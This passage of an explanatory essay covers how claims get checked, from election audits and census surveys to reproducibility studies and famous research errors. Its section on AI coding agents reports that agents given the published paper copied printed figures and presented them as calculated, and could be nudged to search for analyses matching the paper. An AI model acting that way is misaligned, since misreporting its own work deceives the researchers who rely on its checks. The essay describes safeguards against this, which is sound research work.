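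Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026, under a law from 2021. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that 16 states already use the method, by the Texas Secretary of State's count. The audited contests include the US Senate race, which James Talarico won by 12 percentage points. Critics called the audit inadequate and demanded a hand count of every ballot. But at that margin and a 5 percent limit, the formulas require only about 52 ballots by comparison or 420 by polling, so a full count would add little assurance about who got more votes. One critic also wanted the state to check voters' citizenship and addresses, which neither an audit of ballots nor a full hand count does.

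Software can also recheck every ballot. After the May 2026 primary, Georgia analysed images of all 2,081,900 ballot cards and found 159 discrepancies, according to the Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026). The audit covered 1,785 contests, including small ones that a statewide sample would hardly touch. But the images come from scanners, so checking them protects less against tampering with the scanners than checking the paper ballots does.

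### The survey that checks the US census

An election auditor can re-examine the ballots, but someone checking a census has to find people again, including people the census missed, and no list of those people exists.

The US Census Bureau checks its census with a Post-Enumeration Survey, described in its *Post-Enumeration Surveys*. Interviewers survey a sample of the population independently of the census, and staff match the people they find, case by case, with the census records. Suppose a census correctly counts 900 people in a town. The survey finds 500 people there, and 450 of them are in the census. This suggests that the census counted 90 percent of residents, so the estimated population is 900/0.9 = 1,000, and the census missed an estimated 100.

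For 2020, the survey found no statistically significant error in the national total. PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census* gives the estimate as a 0.24 percent undercount. But the census undercounted men aged 30 to 49 by 3.05 percent and overcounted women aged 50 and over by 2.63 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports no statistically significant error in the other 36 states or the District of Columbia.

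A total can be right even when many of its entries are wrong. In 2010 the census missed 16.0 million people. It also included 10.0 million records that were duplicates or otherwise wrong, and 6.0 million people the Bureau had added by statistical estimation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Post Enumeration Survey Overview* puts the net error at 36,000 people, with a standard error of 429,000. The count is therefore good enough to support a claim about the national population, but not a claim that the census reached everybody.

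The method assumes that people missed by the census are no more likely than others to be missed by the survey. But a family that leaves a baby off one form may well leave it off the other, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the resulting error. The undercount of children under five was 2.79 percent according to the survey, but 5.4 percent according to an estimate based mainly on records of births, deaths and migration.

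The 2020 census cost about 14 billion dollars and tried to reach some 140 million homes. The survey used to check it sampled roughly 160,000, about one in 900. The sample had to be that large to detect errors of a fraction of a percent and to produce estimates for each state, since a small state needs nearly as large a sample as a big one for the same precision. The survey was also slow. Its fieldwork ran from January 2020 to February 2022, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, and the first results came out almost a year after the census had determined how many seats each state would have in the House of Representatives.

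### When a sample can certify a total

A sample is only as reliable as the records it is drawn from. Verified Voting's *Differences Between RLA Methods* (2020) lists the requirements for every risk-limiting audit, including voter-marked paper ballots, an unbroken chain of custody, and a manifest that records each container and how many ballots it holds. If someone swaps the ballots before the audit, the audit can confirm the wrong winner.

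The list also has to be complete. A box of ballots that nobody scanned has no machine records, so auditors who draw from the records will never select it. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) cites a result that such an audit limits the risk of confirming a wrong outcome as long as there are at least as many records as ballots. The same problem arises if a ministry says 40,000 people completed its job-training programme and a checker phones 300 people from its list. If all 300 confirm, the rule of three limits the share of false names to about 1 percent, but the calls would never reveal trainees whom the ministry left off.

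The sample has to be random, and nobody who could alter the records may know in advance which ones will be drawn. Texas officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public. In Colorado, the digits from such a roll go into a number generator that selects the ballots. The state has to finalize its machine records before the roll, because otherwise someone who had falsified them could correct the few that the auditors will see.

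Finally, the claim has to be a sum or an average in which no single entry counts for much. One ballot can change a margin by at most two votes, so a wrong outcome in a race that isn't close requires many wrong records, and a small sample of ballots is likely to include one. Sampling whole batches is less reliable. In a 2008 audit in Marin County, California, officials drew 12 of 16 batches. If only one of the 16 had contained a serious error, they would have had a 25 percent chance of missing it.

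Suppose a register of 10,000 payments adds up to 15 million dollars, and one payment of 5,000 dollars is recorded as 5 million. A random sample of 62 payments has a 0.6 percent chance of including that entry. The checker would have to read 9,500 payments to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Accountants instead draw entries with probability proportional to their recorded size. Because the false entry makes up a third of the recorded total, eight draws have a 96 percent chance of including it. But this method would almost never catch the opposite error, a payment of 5 million dollars recorded as 500 dollars.

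That remedy isn't available for a computer program, because the code doesn't show how much each line matters to the result. If one of 5,000 lines is wrong and changes the result, a random sample of 60 lines has a 1.2 percent chance of including it. Single errors like this have changed the headline results of published studies. Freivalds' test can catch one wrong entry among a million only because matrix multiplication lets the checker combine a whole row into one total, and nobody knows how to do that with the lines of an economist's code.

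## Rerunning and reanalysing a study on the same data

A checker normally runs all of an economist's code, because a small sample can easily miss the line that matters. Computer time is cheap, and a checker who has all the materials can see whether two numbers match without having an opinion about economics. In practice, much of the work is dealing with missing files and old software.

### What a rerun takes and what it establishes

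For the job-training programme, a complete replication package would contain the raw earnings records, the code that cleans them, the final dataset, the code that analyses it, and a README, which is a text file explaining what to run and in what order. The checker then has four things to do:

1. Confirm that no files are missing.
2. Rebuild the software environment. The code may need add-on packages that the checker hasn't installed, or fail in a newer version of the programming language. It may also refer to a folder that exists only on the author's laptop.
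3. Run the code from start to finish.
4. Compare the output with the printed tables, number by number. If the analysis uses random numbers, the last digits may change from run to run, so the checker has to decide how large a difference to accept.

A rerun that matches the published results rules out typing errors in the tables, results left over from an older version of the data, and numbers that were never calculated. But a rerun repeats any mistakes in the code. If a survey used 999,999 to mean "refused to answer" and the code treats that as a person's earnings, every rerun will produce the same inflated average.

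A failed rerun often shows even less. If the code stops because a file is missing, the claim may still be true.

### How often reruns succeed

The first 110 articles that the Institute for Replication checked, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, were published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. Brodeur and colleagues report that teams could reproduce the results 85 percent of the time. They didn't count it as a failure if a team had to correct a folder name or install a package. They warn that the figure may be an upper bound, because these journals enforce data sharing and the sample has unusually many studies that use public data. About 90 percent of articles in the journals had a replication package by 2021–23, up from 59 percent in 2014.

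Older papers do worse, mostly because their authors shared less. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, examined social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24 percent of 600 papers. Researchers tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and matched them exactly for 54 percent and at least approximately for 74 percent.

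In psychology, 67 teams checked 64 articles that one leading journal published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, found that success depended heavily on which data the teams started from, as it had in SCORE:

| Papers | What the checker started from | Reproduced in full |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and political science, 2022–23 | usually the final dataset and code | 85 percent |
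| SCORE, 2009–18 | the authors' data and code | 77 percent |
| SCORE, 2009–18 | public sources, with the dataset rebuilt | 11 percent |
| *Psychological Science*, 2024–25 | the final dataset | 58.2 percent |
| *Psychological Science*, 2024–25 | the raw data | 28.4 percent |

Starting from raw data is harder because the checker has to repeat every decision about whom to exclude and how to construct each variable. Missing files also explain much of the gap in psychology, where only 46.3 percent of the articles came with complete raw data. If all the full successes were among those articles, their success rate was about 61 percent.

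Clear instructions also seem to help. Of the 16 packages with a clear README, 14 were fully reproducible from the final dataset, compared with about half of the rest. As the post points out, authors who write clear instructions may also write better code, so the README may not be the cause.

Besides rerunning the analyses, the psychology teams looked for mistakes and found at least one coding or reporting error in about 63 percent of articles. Most of the errors were minor, but about a quarter of all the articles had one that could affect the estimates or their interpretation. Some packages appeared to have changed since publication, so a checker couldn't always tell whether a discrepancy had been there from the start.

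Reproducing a study's results sometimes requires help from its authors. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues tried to reproduce 25 articles from the same journal that had received badges for open data in 2014 and 2015. They succeeded with 9 on their own and with 6 more after contacting the authors. Such help becomes harder to get as authors change jobs, lose files or die.

### What AI agents do to the cost

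The Institute's teams spend an average of 13 days rerunning and reanalysing each article. If a researcher's time costs 400 dollars a day, that comes to 5,200 dollars for one person, and teams at the Institute's events have three to five members. AI agents can now do most of the work of the rerun itself.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. To separate the agents' mistakes from mistakes in the original studies, they kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus 10 tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Anthropic's Claude Code, using the model Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 percent. Claude Code got every task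 right for 78.0 percent of the papers, and Codex for 35.8 percent.

Much of the difference came from the software environment. The packages had the usual problems, such as missing add-ons and references to folders on someone else's computer. Claude Code fixed these every time, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8 percent of tasks. In 2024, the best agent scored only 19 percent on the hardest part of an earlier benchmark, which also covered computer science and medicine.

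An AI agent can't rerun a study if the authors haven't posted the necessary files. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI workflow for reproducing studies that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects. The workflow reproduced 87 percent of 92 studies from start to finish, and incomplete materials caused all the failures. AI doesn't always help people check studies, either. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers with AI assistance were no better at assessing reproducibility than those without it.

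### Agents that copy the printed number

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their test with one change, giving the agents the published paper along with the data and code. Claude Code's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4 to 94.5 percent. But on the 10 impossible tasks, where the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result from the files, its accuracy fell from 100 to 63.3 percent, and Codex's fell from 100 to 90 percent. Each agent did every task three times, so Claude Code was wrong in 11 of its 30 attempts at these tasks.

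The agents tended to copy the number from the paper and report it as if they had calculated it. Checking that number against the paper's printed table compares it with itself, so the check always succeeds, and a study with a missing dataset is counted as successfully reproduced. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would also have concluded that giving the agent the paper was an improvement.

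A less obvious version of the problem is trying different analyses until one gives the published number. Alizadeh and colleagues found that they could push agents towards this with instructions that emphasised agreement with the paper. People can do the same, especially if they want to please the original authors. The best protection is to keep the published results from whoever does the calculation and have someone else compare the two.

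### Rebuilding the code from the paper

An agent that never sees the results can also do without the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested whether agents could reproduce results from the data and a description of the methods. In early versions of the system, agents that could see the results often copied them, so the researchers designed it to prevent this:

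1. One AI model extracts the methods from the paper and produces empty copies of its tables.
2. An agent writes new code to fill in the tables, without access to the paper, the original code or the results.
3. A program compares each number with the original.
4. Another agent looks for the cause of each discrepancy.

Separate audits check whether the agent opened forbidden files or typed in results without calculating them.

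The test covered 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had already classified as fully reproducible. For the three best agents, between 85 and 91 percent of the rebuilt regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals. For the best agent, over 80 percent differed from the originals by no more than 1.96 times the original standard error. This standard is loose. For example, an original estimate of 5 percent with a standard error of 2 points would allow anything from 1.1 to 8.9 percent.

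Rebuilding an analysis with new code can expose mistakes that rerunning the original code would repeat. If the original code counted "refused to answer" as earnings of 999,999 and the new code leaves those people out, the two estimates will differ. But a difference may also mean that the paper left something out. The original packages averaged 5,599 lines of code, far more than a methods section can describe. A paper might mention removing outliers without saying that these were the top 1 percent of earners. Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the errors to incomplete descriptions, and fewer to agents misunderstanding or ignoring the description.

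The best agent also cost more to run because it used far more tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for. A ministry checking one important study can probably afford it, but the price matters more for someone checking thousands.

### Discrepancies in 3,460 articles

Schwartz and colleagues checked 4,452 replication packages, all those available for articles published since 2000 in five top economics journals. Their automated workflow flagged discrepancies in about 78 percent of the articles or their appendices.

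This can be consistent with the Institute's finding that 85 percent of results in leading journals are reproducible, because one mismatched number is enough to put an article on a list of those with discrepancies. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' test had an average of 296 numbers and other entries in their main tables. If each of 296 numbers had a 0.5 percent chance of not matching, independently of the others, about 77 percent of papers would have at least one mismatch, even though nearly all the numbers would be right.

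One person spending a day on each of the 3,460 flagged articles would need about 13 years to work out which discrepancies matter. So far, AI has reduced the work of finding discrepancies much more than the work of judging them. The workflow also made calculations in 496 articles more than ten times faster without losing accuracy, so future reruns and reanalyses of those articles will take less time.

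### Reanalysis by one team and by many

A correct calculation can still depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether the training study includes people who moved abroad. In the Institute's project, results survived changes to some choices better than others. When teams added or redefined control variables (characteristics the analysis adjusts for, such as age), 78 percent of the significant estimates stayed significant with the same sign. When they changed the sample, such as by excluding outliers, 64 percent did. When they measured the outcome differently, 45 percent did, though this figure comes from only 96 estimates.

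These rates can make the results look more fragile than they are. If a reanalysis lowers the training programme's estimated effect from 5 to 3.8 percent, with the same standard error of 2 points, the effect is no longer statistically significant, even though the two estimates are close. Across the project, the median effect after reanalysis was 99 percent of the published one, and only three studies lost all their significant results.

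Unusually many published estimates were just above the threshold for statistical significance, and this bunching disappeared in the reanalyses. Brodeur and colleagues call this strong evidence of publication bias. More experienced teams found the published results less robust, so the result of a reanalysis depends partly on who does it.

In a many-analysts study, several researchers or teams independently answer the same question with the same data, which shows how much the answer depends on the analyst. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), part of SCORE, reports reanalyses of one claim from each of 100 studies, with at least five analysts per claim. 34 percent of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, and 74 percent reached the same conclusion. Another 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the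 opposite effect.

The study counted two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations. Suppose people like the trainees earn 20,000 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000. An effect of 5 percent is then 1,000 dollars, and anything from 500 to 1,500 dollars (2.5 to 7.5 percent) counts as the same result. Agreement rose to 57 percent when the tolerance was four times as wide. In the example, that wider range runs from −5 to 15 percent, so a finding that the programme lowered earnings could count as a match.

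Analysts can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the claim that the programme raised earnings can mean more than one thing. One analyst may compare everyone's earnings, counting the unemployed as zero, while another compares only people with jobs.

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner reports a study in which 146 teams estimated the same causal effect. Their central estimates were broadly similar, but individual results varied a lot. Requiring teams to use the same research design made them agree less, partly because some made mistakes in following it. Restricting how they cleaned and prepared the data improved agreement. Data preparation is the part of a study that authors are least likely to share, so checkers often can't see the choices that matter most.

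Variation between the researchers was often about as large as the chance error that a standard error measures. If that were true of the training study, and the two kinds of error were independent, the combined standard error would be √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval, originally 1.1 to 8.9 percent, would widen to −0.5 to 10.5 percent, which includes zero.

### Dropping a few observations

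Another form of reanalysis keeps the method and removes some data. Suppose a small study compares 100 trainees with 100 other people. The other people earn 20,000 dollars on average. Ninety-nine of the trainees also average 20,000 dollars, and one earns 120,000. The trainees' average is therefore 21,000 dollars, so the estimated effect of the training is 5 percent, but it falls to zero when the high earner is removed.

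Schwartz and colleagues applied this kind of test to 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, removing a single unit, such as a person or a country, changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent. A change that large either reverses the estimate's sign or more than doubles its size.

The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because percentages exaggerate changes in small estimates. If an estimate is 0.1 percent with a standard error of 2 points, a shift of 0.2 points changes it by 200 percent but makes no practical difference. When the estimate is the difference between two averages and researchers calculate the standard error from the spread within each group, removing one person can't move the estimate by more than one standard error, because an extreme value also increases the spread. In that case, removing one person can change the estimate by more than 100 percent only if it was smaller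 than its standard error, which means it was far from statistically significant. An article may therefore be among the 963 because of an estimate that its authors never claimed was different from zero.

More complicated analyses don't always have this limit. In a regression on a few dozen countries, one country with an unusual combination of characteristics can largely determine an estimate, even one that appears statistically significant.

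Testing the removal of several observations takes more work. With 10,000 people, there are 10,000 ways to remove one but more than 10³³ ways to remove ten. A shortcut is to estimate how strongly each person affects the result and remove the ten with the most influence in one direction. If the result disappears, the list of ten people shows that it is fragile, and anyone can confirm this with one rerun. If the result survives, removing a different ten might still overturn it.

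A fragile result may still be true. Perhaps the trainee who earned 120,000 dollars started a successful business because of the programme. The average effect on those 100 people would then really be 5 percent, but a ministry that trained another 100 might see no effect. Or someone may have typed 120,000 instead of 12,000. The test shows which record to look up first, and looking up one record is usually much less work than redoing the study.

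Surviving the test doesn't show that a result is true either, because the trainees may still have been more ambitious than the comparison group.

Experts may disagree about whether a finding holds even after a detailed reanalysis. In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson published a study of how colonial-era institutions affect countries' incomes today. David Albouy challenged its data in 2012. In *Seeking scientific consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues asked 352 experts, mostly scholars who had cited one of these articles or a similar one, whether the original results still held. The experts reached no consensus, though slightly more of them leaned towards Albouy.

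## Short checks that overturned influential findings

In some disputes, though not the one over colonial institutions, a critic found a serious problem within days of opening the right file or by redoing a single multiplication. Some critics needed only the published paper, but one study took a university's internal review, so checking is not always as easy as these famous cases make it look.

### A missing zero

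In September 2024 the American non-profit Toxic-Free Future published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household items. The study estimated that people who cook with contaminated utensils take in 34,700 nanograms a day of the flame retardant BDE-209. It described this as close to the US reference dose, the amount unlikely to do harm. RNZ's *Error in viral black plastic spatula study results in ten-fold overestimation* (2024) reports that the study made headlines around the world. According to Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*, many people began considering wooden or metal utensils instead.

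The reference dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is 420,000 nanograms a day, but the study gave 42,000. The estimated intake was therefore about 8 percent of the reference dose, not 83 percent. Anyone with the paper could have checked the multiplication in a minute, but the error took about three months to become public.

Liu, Brandsma and Schreder apologised for the mistake in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*. They now put the intake an order of magnitude below the reference dose, but say the error doesn't affect their overall conclusion. Popular Science's *Recent panic over black plastic started with a math error* reports their view that any amount of these chemicals is arguably too much, an argument that doesn't depend on the reference dose. The error also doesn't affect the product measurements, which found BDE-209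 in 14 of the 203 products.

The 34,700 figure was doubtful too. It relied on an experiment in which other researchers kept bits of black plastic in olive oil at 160°C for 15 minutes. According to an article from McGill University, this is very different from turning an egg with a spatula, and people don't swallow all the oil they fry with. The first correction had fixed the multiplication but not the formula used to estimate exposure, which Liu and colleagues (2025) corrected in a second corrigendum.

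### GRIM and statcheck

Software can look for contradictions between printed numbers in thousands of papers. Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced a test called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible. Suppose 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the paper contains a mistake somewhere.

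GRIM misses many errors. With 28 people, a mean of whole-number scores can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a mean with random wrong decimals passes 28 percent of the time. With 100 people or more, every pair can occur, so the test can't catch any errors. The same is true of 28 people if each person's score is the average of four questions, because they then count as 112.

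A correct mean always passes the test if the data are whole numbers and the checker knows the sample size and how the mean was rounded, but these conditions don't always hold. A mean of 5.19 is possible with 27 people (140/27), so perhaps one person skipped the question. In one article that failed the test, the cause was a harmless mix-up in the reported group sizes.

*The GRIM Test*, the published version of Brown and Heathers' work, reports a survey of 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 were suitable for the test. Of these, 36 appeared to have at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. The test can't distinguish a typing error from an invented result, so Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 articles.

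Statcheck, another program, recalculates p-values. If a paper reports a test statistic of *t* = 2.10 with 53 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of participants minus the number of averages estimated), the two-sided p-value is 0.04. Statcheck would flag a printed value of 0.01 as an inconsistency and 0.06 as a gross inconsistency, because 0.06 is above the usual 5 percent threshold and the correct value is below it. A paper that correctly reports a one-sided test would print 0.02, which the program can wrongly flag as an error.

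Statcheck's developers ran it on more than 250,000 p-values published in eight major psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the articles that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency that may have affected a conclusion. The problem did not get worse over the period. The original program reads only results in a standard format. A newer version that uses AI to find results in other formats was 97 to 99 percent accurate in tests.

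Someone who invents a dataset and analyses it correctly will pass both tests.

### Five missing countries and one bad year

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which covered 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They reported that average growth was about 3 to 4 percent a year when public debt was below 90 percent of GDP and −0.1 percent when it was above. The paper was the only evidence on debt and growth that the US Republican politician Paul Ryan cited in his 2013 budget plan. George Osborne, the British finance minister, also cited it often.

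Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's figures from the data they had posted. He couldn't, because the files didn't show which years and methods they had used. On 4 April 2013 they sent him their working spreadsheet, and 11 days later he and two professors posted a critique. The later journal version, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013), describes three main problems. A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The analysis also excluded several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Finally, it gave each country the same weight, regardless of how many years that country's debt had been above 90 percent of GDP.

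Only seven countries were left in the high-debt group. Their growth rates were 2.9 percent (Greece), 2.4 (Ireland), 1.0 (Italy), 0.7 (Japan), −7.9 (New Zealand), 2.4 (United Kingdom) and −2.0 (United States), which average −0.1. The British figure covered 19 years, while New Zealand's came from 1951 alone and was miscopied from −7.6. Without New Zealand, the average is 1.2 percent.

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90 percent of GDP |
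|---|---|
| As published | −0.1 percent |
| With the formula and the miscopied figure corrected | 0.3 percent |
| With the excluded years added as well | 1.9 percent |
| With every year also given equal weight | 2.2 percent |

Correcting the famous spreadsheet error changed the result much less than adding the excluded years did. The size of each effect also depends on which other problems are present. On its own, the spreadsheet error would have lowered the average from 2.2 to 1.9 percent.

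In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), the two economists accepted the spreadsheet error but denied that they had chosen data selectively. They defended their weighting and said that in public they had always relied on medians, which extreme values affect less. Their *Errata* (2013) gives median growth of 2.9 percent for debt between 60 and 90 percent of GDP. Above 90 percent, it gives 1.9 or 2.5 percent, depending on the historical series used for New Zealand. Their claim that growth is about one percentage point lower above 90 percent holds with the series that gives 1.9 percent, but the gap is only 0.4 points with the other.

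Herndon and colleagues' corrections eliminated the sudden collapse in growth when debt passes 90 percent of GDP, but a weaker association remained, with average growth falling from 3.2 percent to 2.2 percent at that threshold. This does not establish that debt slows growth, since recessions also increase debt. Quartz's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data* (2013) describes another analysis of the same data, which found no evidence that high debt slows growth.

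### Uzbekistan's effect on a global estimate

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research projected that global GDP would be 19 percent lower by 2050, and 62 percent lower by 2100, than without warming. Fergana News, in *Nature: Errors in Data on Uzbekistan Skewed Global Climate Damage Forecasts*, reports that these figures were three times as high as earlier estimates.

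More than a year later, in August 2025, *Nature* published a commentary by researchers at Stanford University. They concluded that errors in the data for Uzbekistan had significantly inflated the global estimates.

One country can have such a large effect because studies of this kind estimate from past data how growth responds to temperature, then apply that estimate to every country. Suppose a dataset has five warm years and five cool ones, and growth was 3 percent in all ten. If someone records one of the warm years as −47 percent, average growth in warm years drops to −7 percent. Warmth then appears to reduce growth by 10 percentage points, and every country's forecast includes that effect. Real datasets are much larger, but one extreme value can still matter, and rerunning the analysis without each country in turn can reveal it.

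Kotz and colleagues said the error came from how the original data had been processed. They corrected it and also changed how their model controls for underlying economic trends. The new estimate for 2050 was 17 percent instead of 19, according to the Daily Herald. Because they made both changes at once, the similar result doesn't mean the Uzbek data had little effect.

*Nature* had also published a second critique. Retraction Watch reported that the three researchers retracted the study in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2025) said that the researchers broadly agreed with the critics, but that their qualitative conclusions, including that climate change substantially reduces productivity, still matched the wider literature. The institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*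 (2025) says that the researchers will submit a new version for peer review.

### Abortion and crime

John Donohue and Steven Levitt argued in 2001 that legalising abortion in the United States had reduced crime about two decades later. Levitt's book *Freakonomics* made the argument famous.

The last part of their analysis compared people of different ages in the same state and year. In Texas in 1995, for example, 18-year-olds had been born after abortion became legal nationwide in 1973, and 25-year-olds had been born before. Comparing the two groups removes the influence of anything that affected everyone in Texas that year, such as a drug epidemic. This comparison requires a separate adjustment for each state in each year, which was missing from the code.

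Foote and Goetz, in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, pointed out the mistake in 2005, four years after the original paper. Finding it required comparing the code with the description in the paper. Foote and Goetz also argued for measuring crime per person. If abortion reduces an age group from 10,000 people to 9,500, and 2 percent of them are arrested either way, arrests fall from 200 to 190 even though nobody has become less likely to commit a crime. Correcting the code and measuring crime per person made the results much weaker.

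Donohue and Levitt (2008), in *Measurement Error, Legalized Abortion, and the Decline in Crime*, acknowledged leaving out the adjustment. They reported that correcting it made the estimates smaller but did not change their sign or statistical significance. They also made new estimates with a better measure of abortion, which counted abortions by the state where women lived rather than where they had the abortion, and allowed for people who later moved.

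*Further Tests of Abortion and Crime*, a response to Donohue and Levitt's work up to 2006, compared abortion rates before and after nationwide legalisation and found little support for a link with crime. The coding error was easy to confirm, and both sides accepted it. They still disagreed about how to measure abortion and which groups to compare, and rerunning the code could not settle either question.

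### Survey answers that looked too regular

LaCour and Green (2014), in *When contact changes minds*, reported that talking to a canvasser could make voters more supportive of same-sex marriage. The effect of talking to a gay canvasser for about 20 minutes seemed to last more than a year. The paper received widespread media attention, according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study*.

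David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) gives a timeline of what happened next. The students started a pilot survey on 6 May 2015, but far fewer people responded than in the original. On 15 May they called the firm they believed had done the original survey, which said it had never heard of the project. They went back to the posted data, and four days later, working with Peter Aronow of Yale, they published a report of eight irregularities.

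One of these concerned a question asking people to rate their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100. Many people choose exactly 50 on such questions. In one control group, 231 of 1,203 people (19 percent) chose 50 in the first round, but only 34 of 1,039 (3 percent) did in the second. The first-round answers, supposedly from Los Angeles County, had the same distribution as those in a 2012 national survey. Six other sets of answers to the same kind of question, including the national survey's answers from California, looked clearly different. Broockman and colleagues could closely imitate the later rounds by adding random noise to the national data.

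Rerunning the analysis would not have exposed any of these irregularities. When Broockman and colleagues reran part of it, the posted data gave exactly the published estimate of 6.8 points. They wrote that no single irregularity was definitive evidence that the data had not been collected as described, but that the combination made them sceptical.

Donald Green, LaCour's co-author, asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal did so on 28 May. *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015) gave as reasons false statements about participant payments and funding. It also mentioned the statistical irregularities and that LaCour had not produced the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. According to iMediaEthics, he said the critics had used the wrong variable from the national survey and that their pilot had not followed his sampling method. He also said he had destroyed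 the raw data because his institution required it, and apologised for misrepresenting the payments and funding. Broockman and colleagues stood by their report.

The retraction left open whether canvassing works. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla published their own study, which, according to NASW (2016), appeared to vindicate the face-to-face approach.

### Data that outsiders could not examine

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. He reported that teams using the tool produced 44 percent more new materials, filed 39 percent more patents and generated 17 percent more product innovations (The Decoder, 2025). The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific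 Misconduct*.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt it and took their concerns to MIT. The university began a confidential review in early February 2025. In May, about six months after the paper appeared, MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record*, in which Acemoglu and Autor say they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. Privacy law and university policy prevent MIT from disclosing the outcome of the review.

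Readers of Herndon and colleagues' critique can redo the averages themselves, but readers of MIT's statement have to take the university's word for it.

### What made the checks cheap

In most of these cases, the critics looked for contradictions in existing records, and one was enough to overturn the finding. They didn't need new measurements of the economy, the climate or flame retardants.

They could do this only with the right records. Herndon needed Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet itself, because the debt data they had posted were not enough. The national survey was not generally available either, but Broockman and Kalla found a copy in the replication files of an unrelated article. Sharing the data from one study can therefore help people check others.

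People also knew where to look because some of the numbers were implausible. New Zealand's −7.9 percent stands out among the seven growth rates, and the canvassing study's response rate had surprised Broockman and Kalla before they suspected anything. If the error had put New Zealand's growth at 1.5 percent, it would have been much harder to notice.

Each of these checks could expose a problem with a finding but couldn't show that the finding was right. A correct reference dose wouldn't have shown that the exposure formula was right, and realistic survey answers wouldn't have shown that anyone had interviewed the voters.

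### The cost of searching

A short check that finds an error in an influential paper becomes news, but one that finds nothing usually isn't published. The famous cases therefore show how quickly someone looking in the right place can find an error, but not how often short checks succeed.

The Institute for Replication's project gives a better idea of how long it takes to overturn a finding, because its teams also reported the checks that overturned nothing. They spent an average of 13 days on each of 110 articles, and three studies lost all their significant results. That is about 480 days for each of the three. The teams were also checking many other things, and someone with good reason to suspect a particular paper should need less time. But even the coding errors that the teams found rarely overturned a result.

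Finding a good reason to suspect a paper also takes work. Herndon failed to reproduce the debt figures several times before he had the spreadsheet. His professors at first assumed he must be wrong, and questioned him for about a month before they believed him, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Broockman had asked several polling firms what a survey like LaCour's would cost, and most of them said they couldn't do it. He and Kalla then spent months planning their own study. The four days from the phone call to the report don't include this work or the years of training that helped them recognise strange survey data.

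Critics also don't look equally hard for every kind of error. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out data for Spain from 1959 to 1980, when its debt was low and growth was fast. Including those years would have strengthened their argument, and they complained that their critics hadn't mentioned this. The journal version of the critique notes the gap but explicitly leaves the implications unexplored. Surprising results probably get more attention too, so the error rate among famous papers may not be typical of others.

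The fact that nobody has found a quick refutation is also only weak evidence in a paper's favour. As with the missing fossils, the search might well have failed even if the paper were wrong.

### Refuting a calculation and proving the opposite

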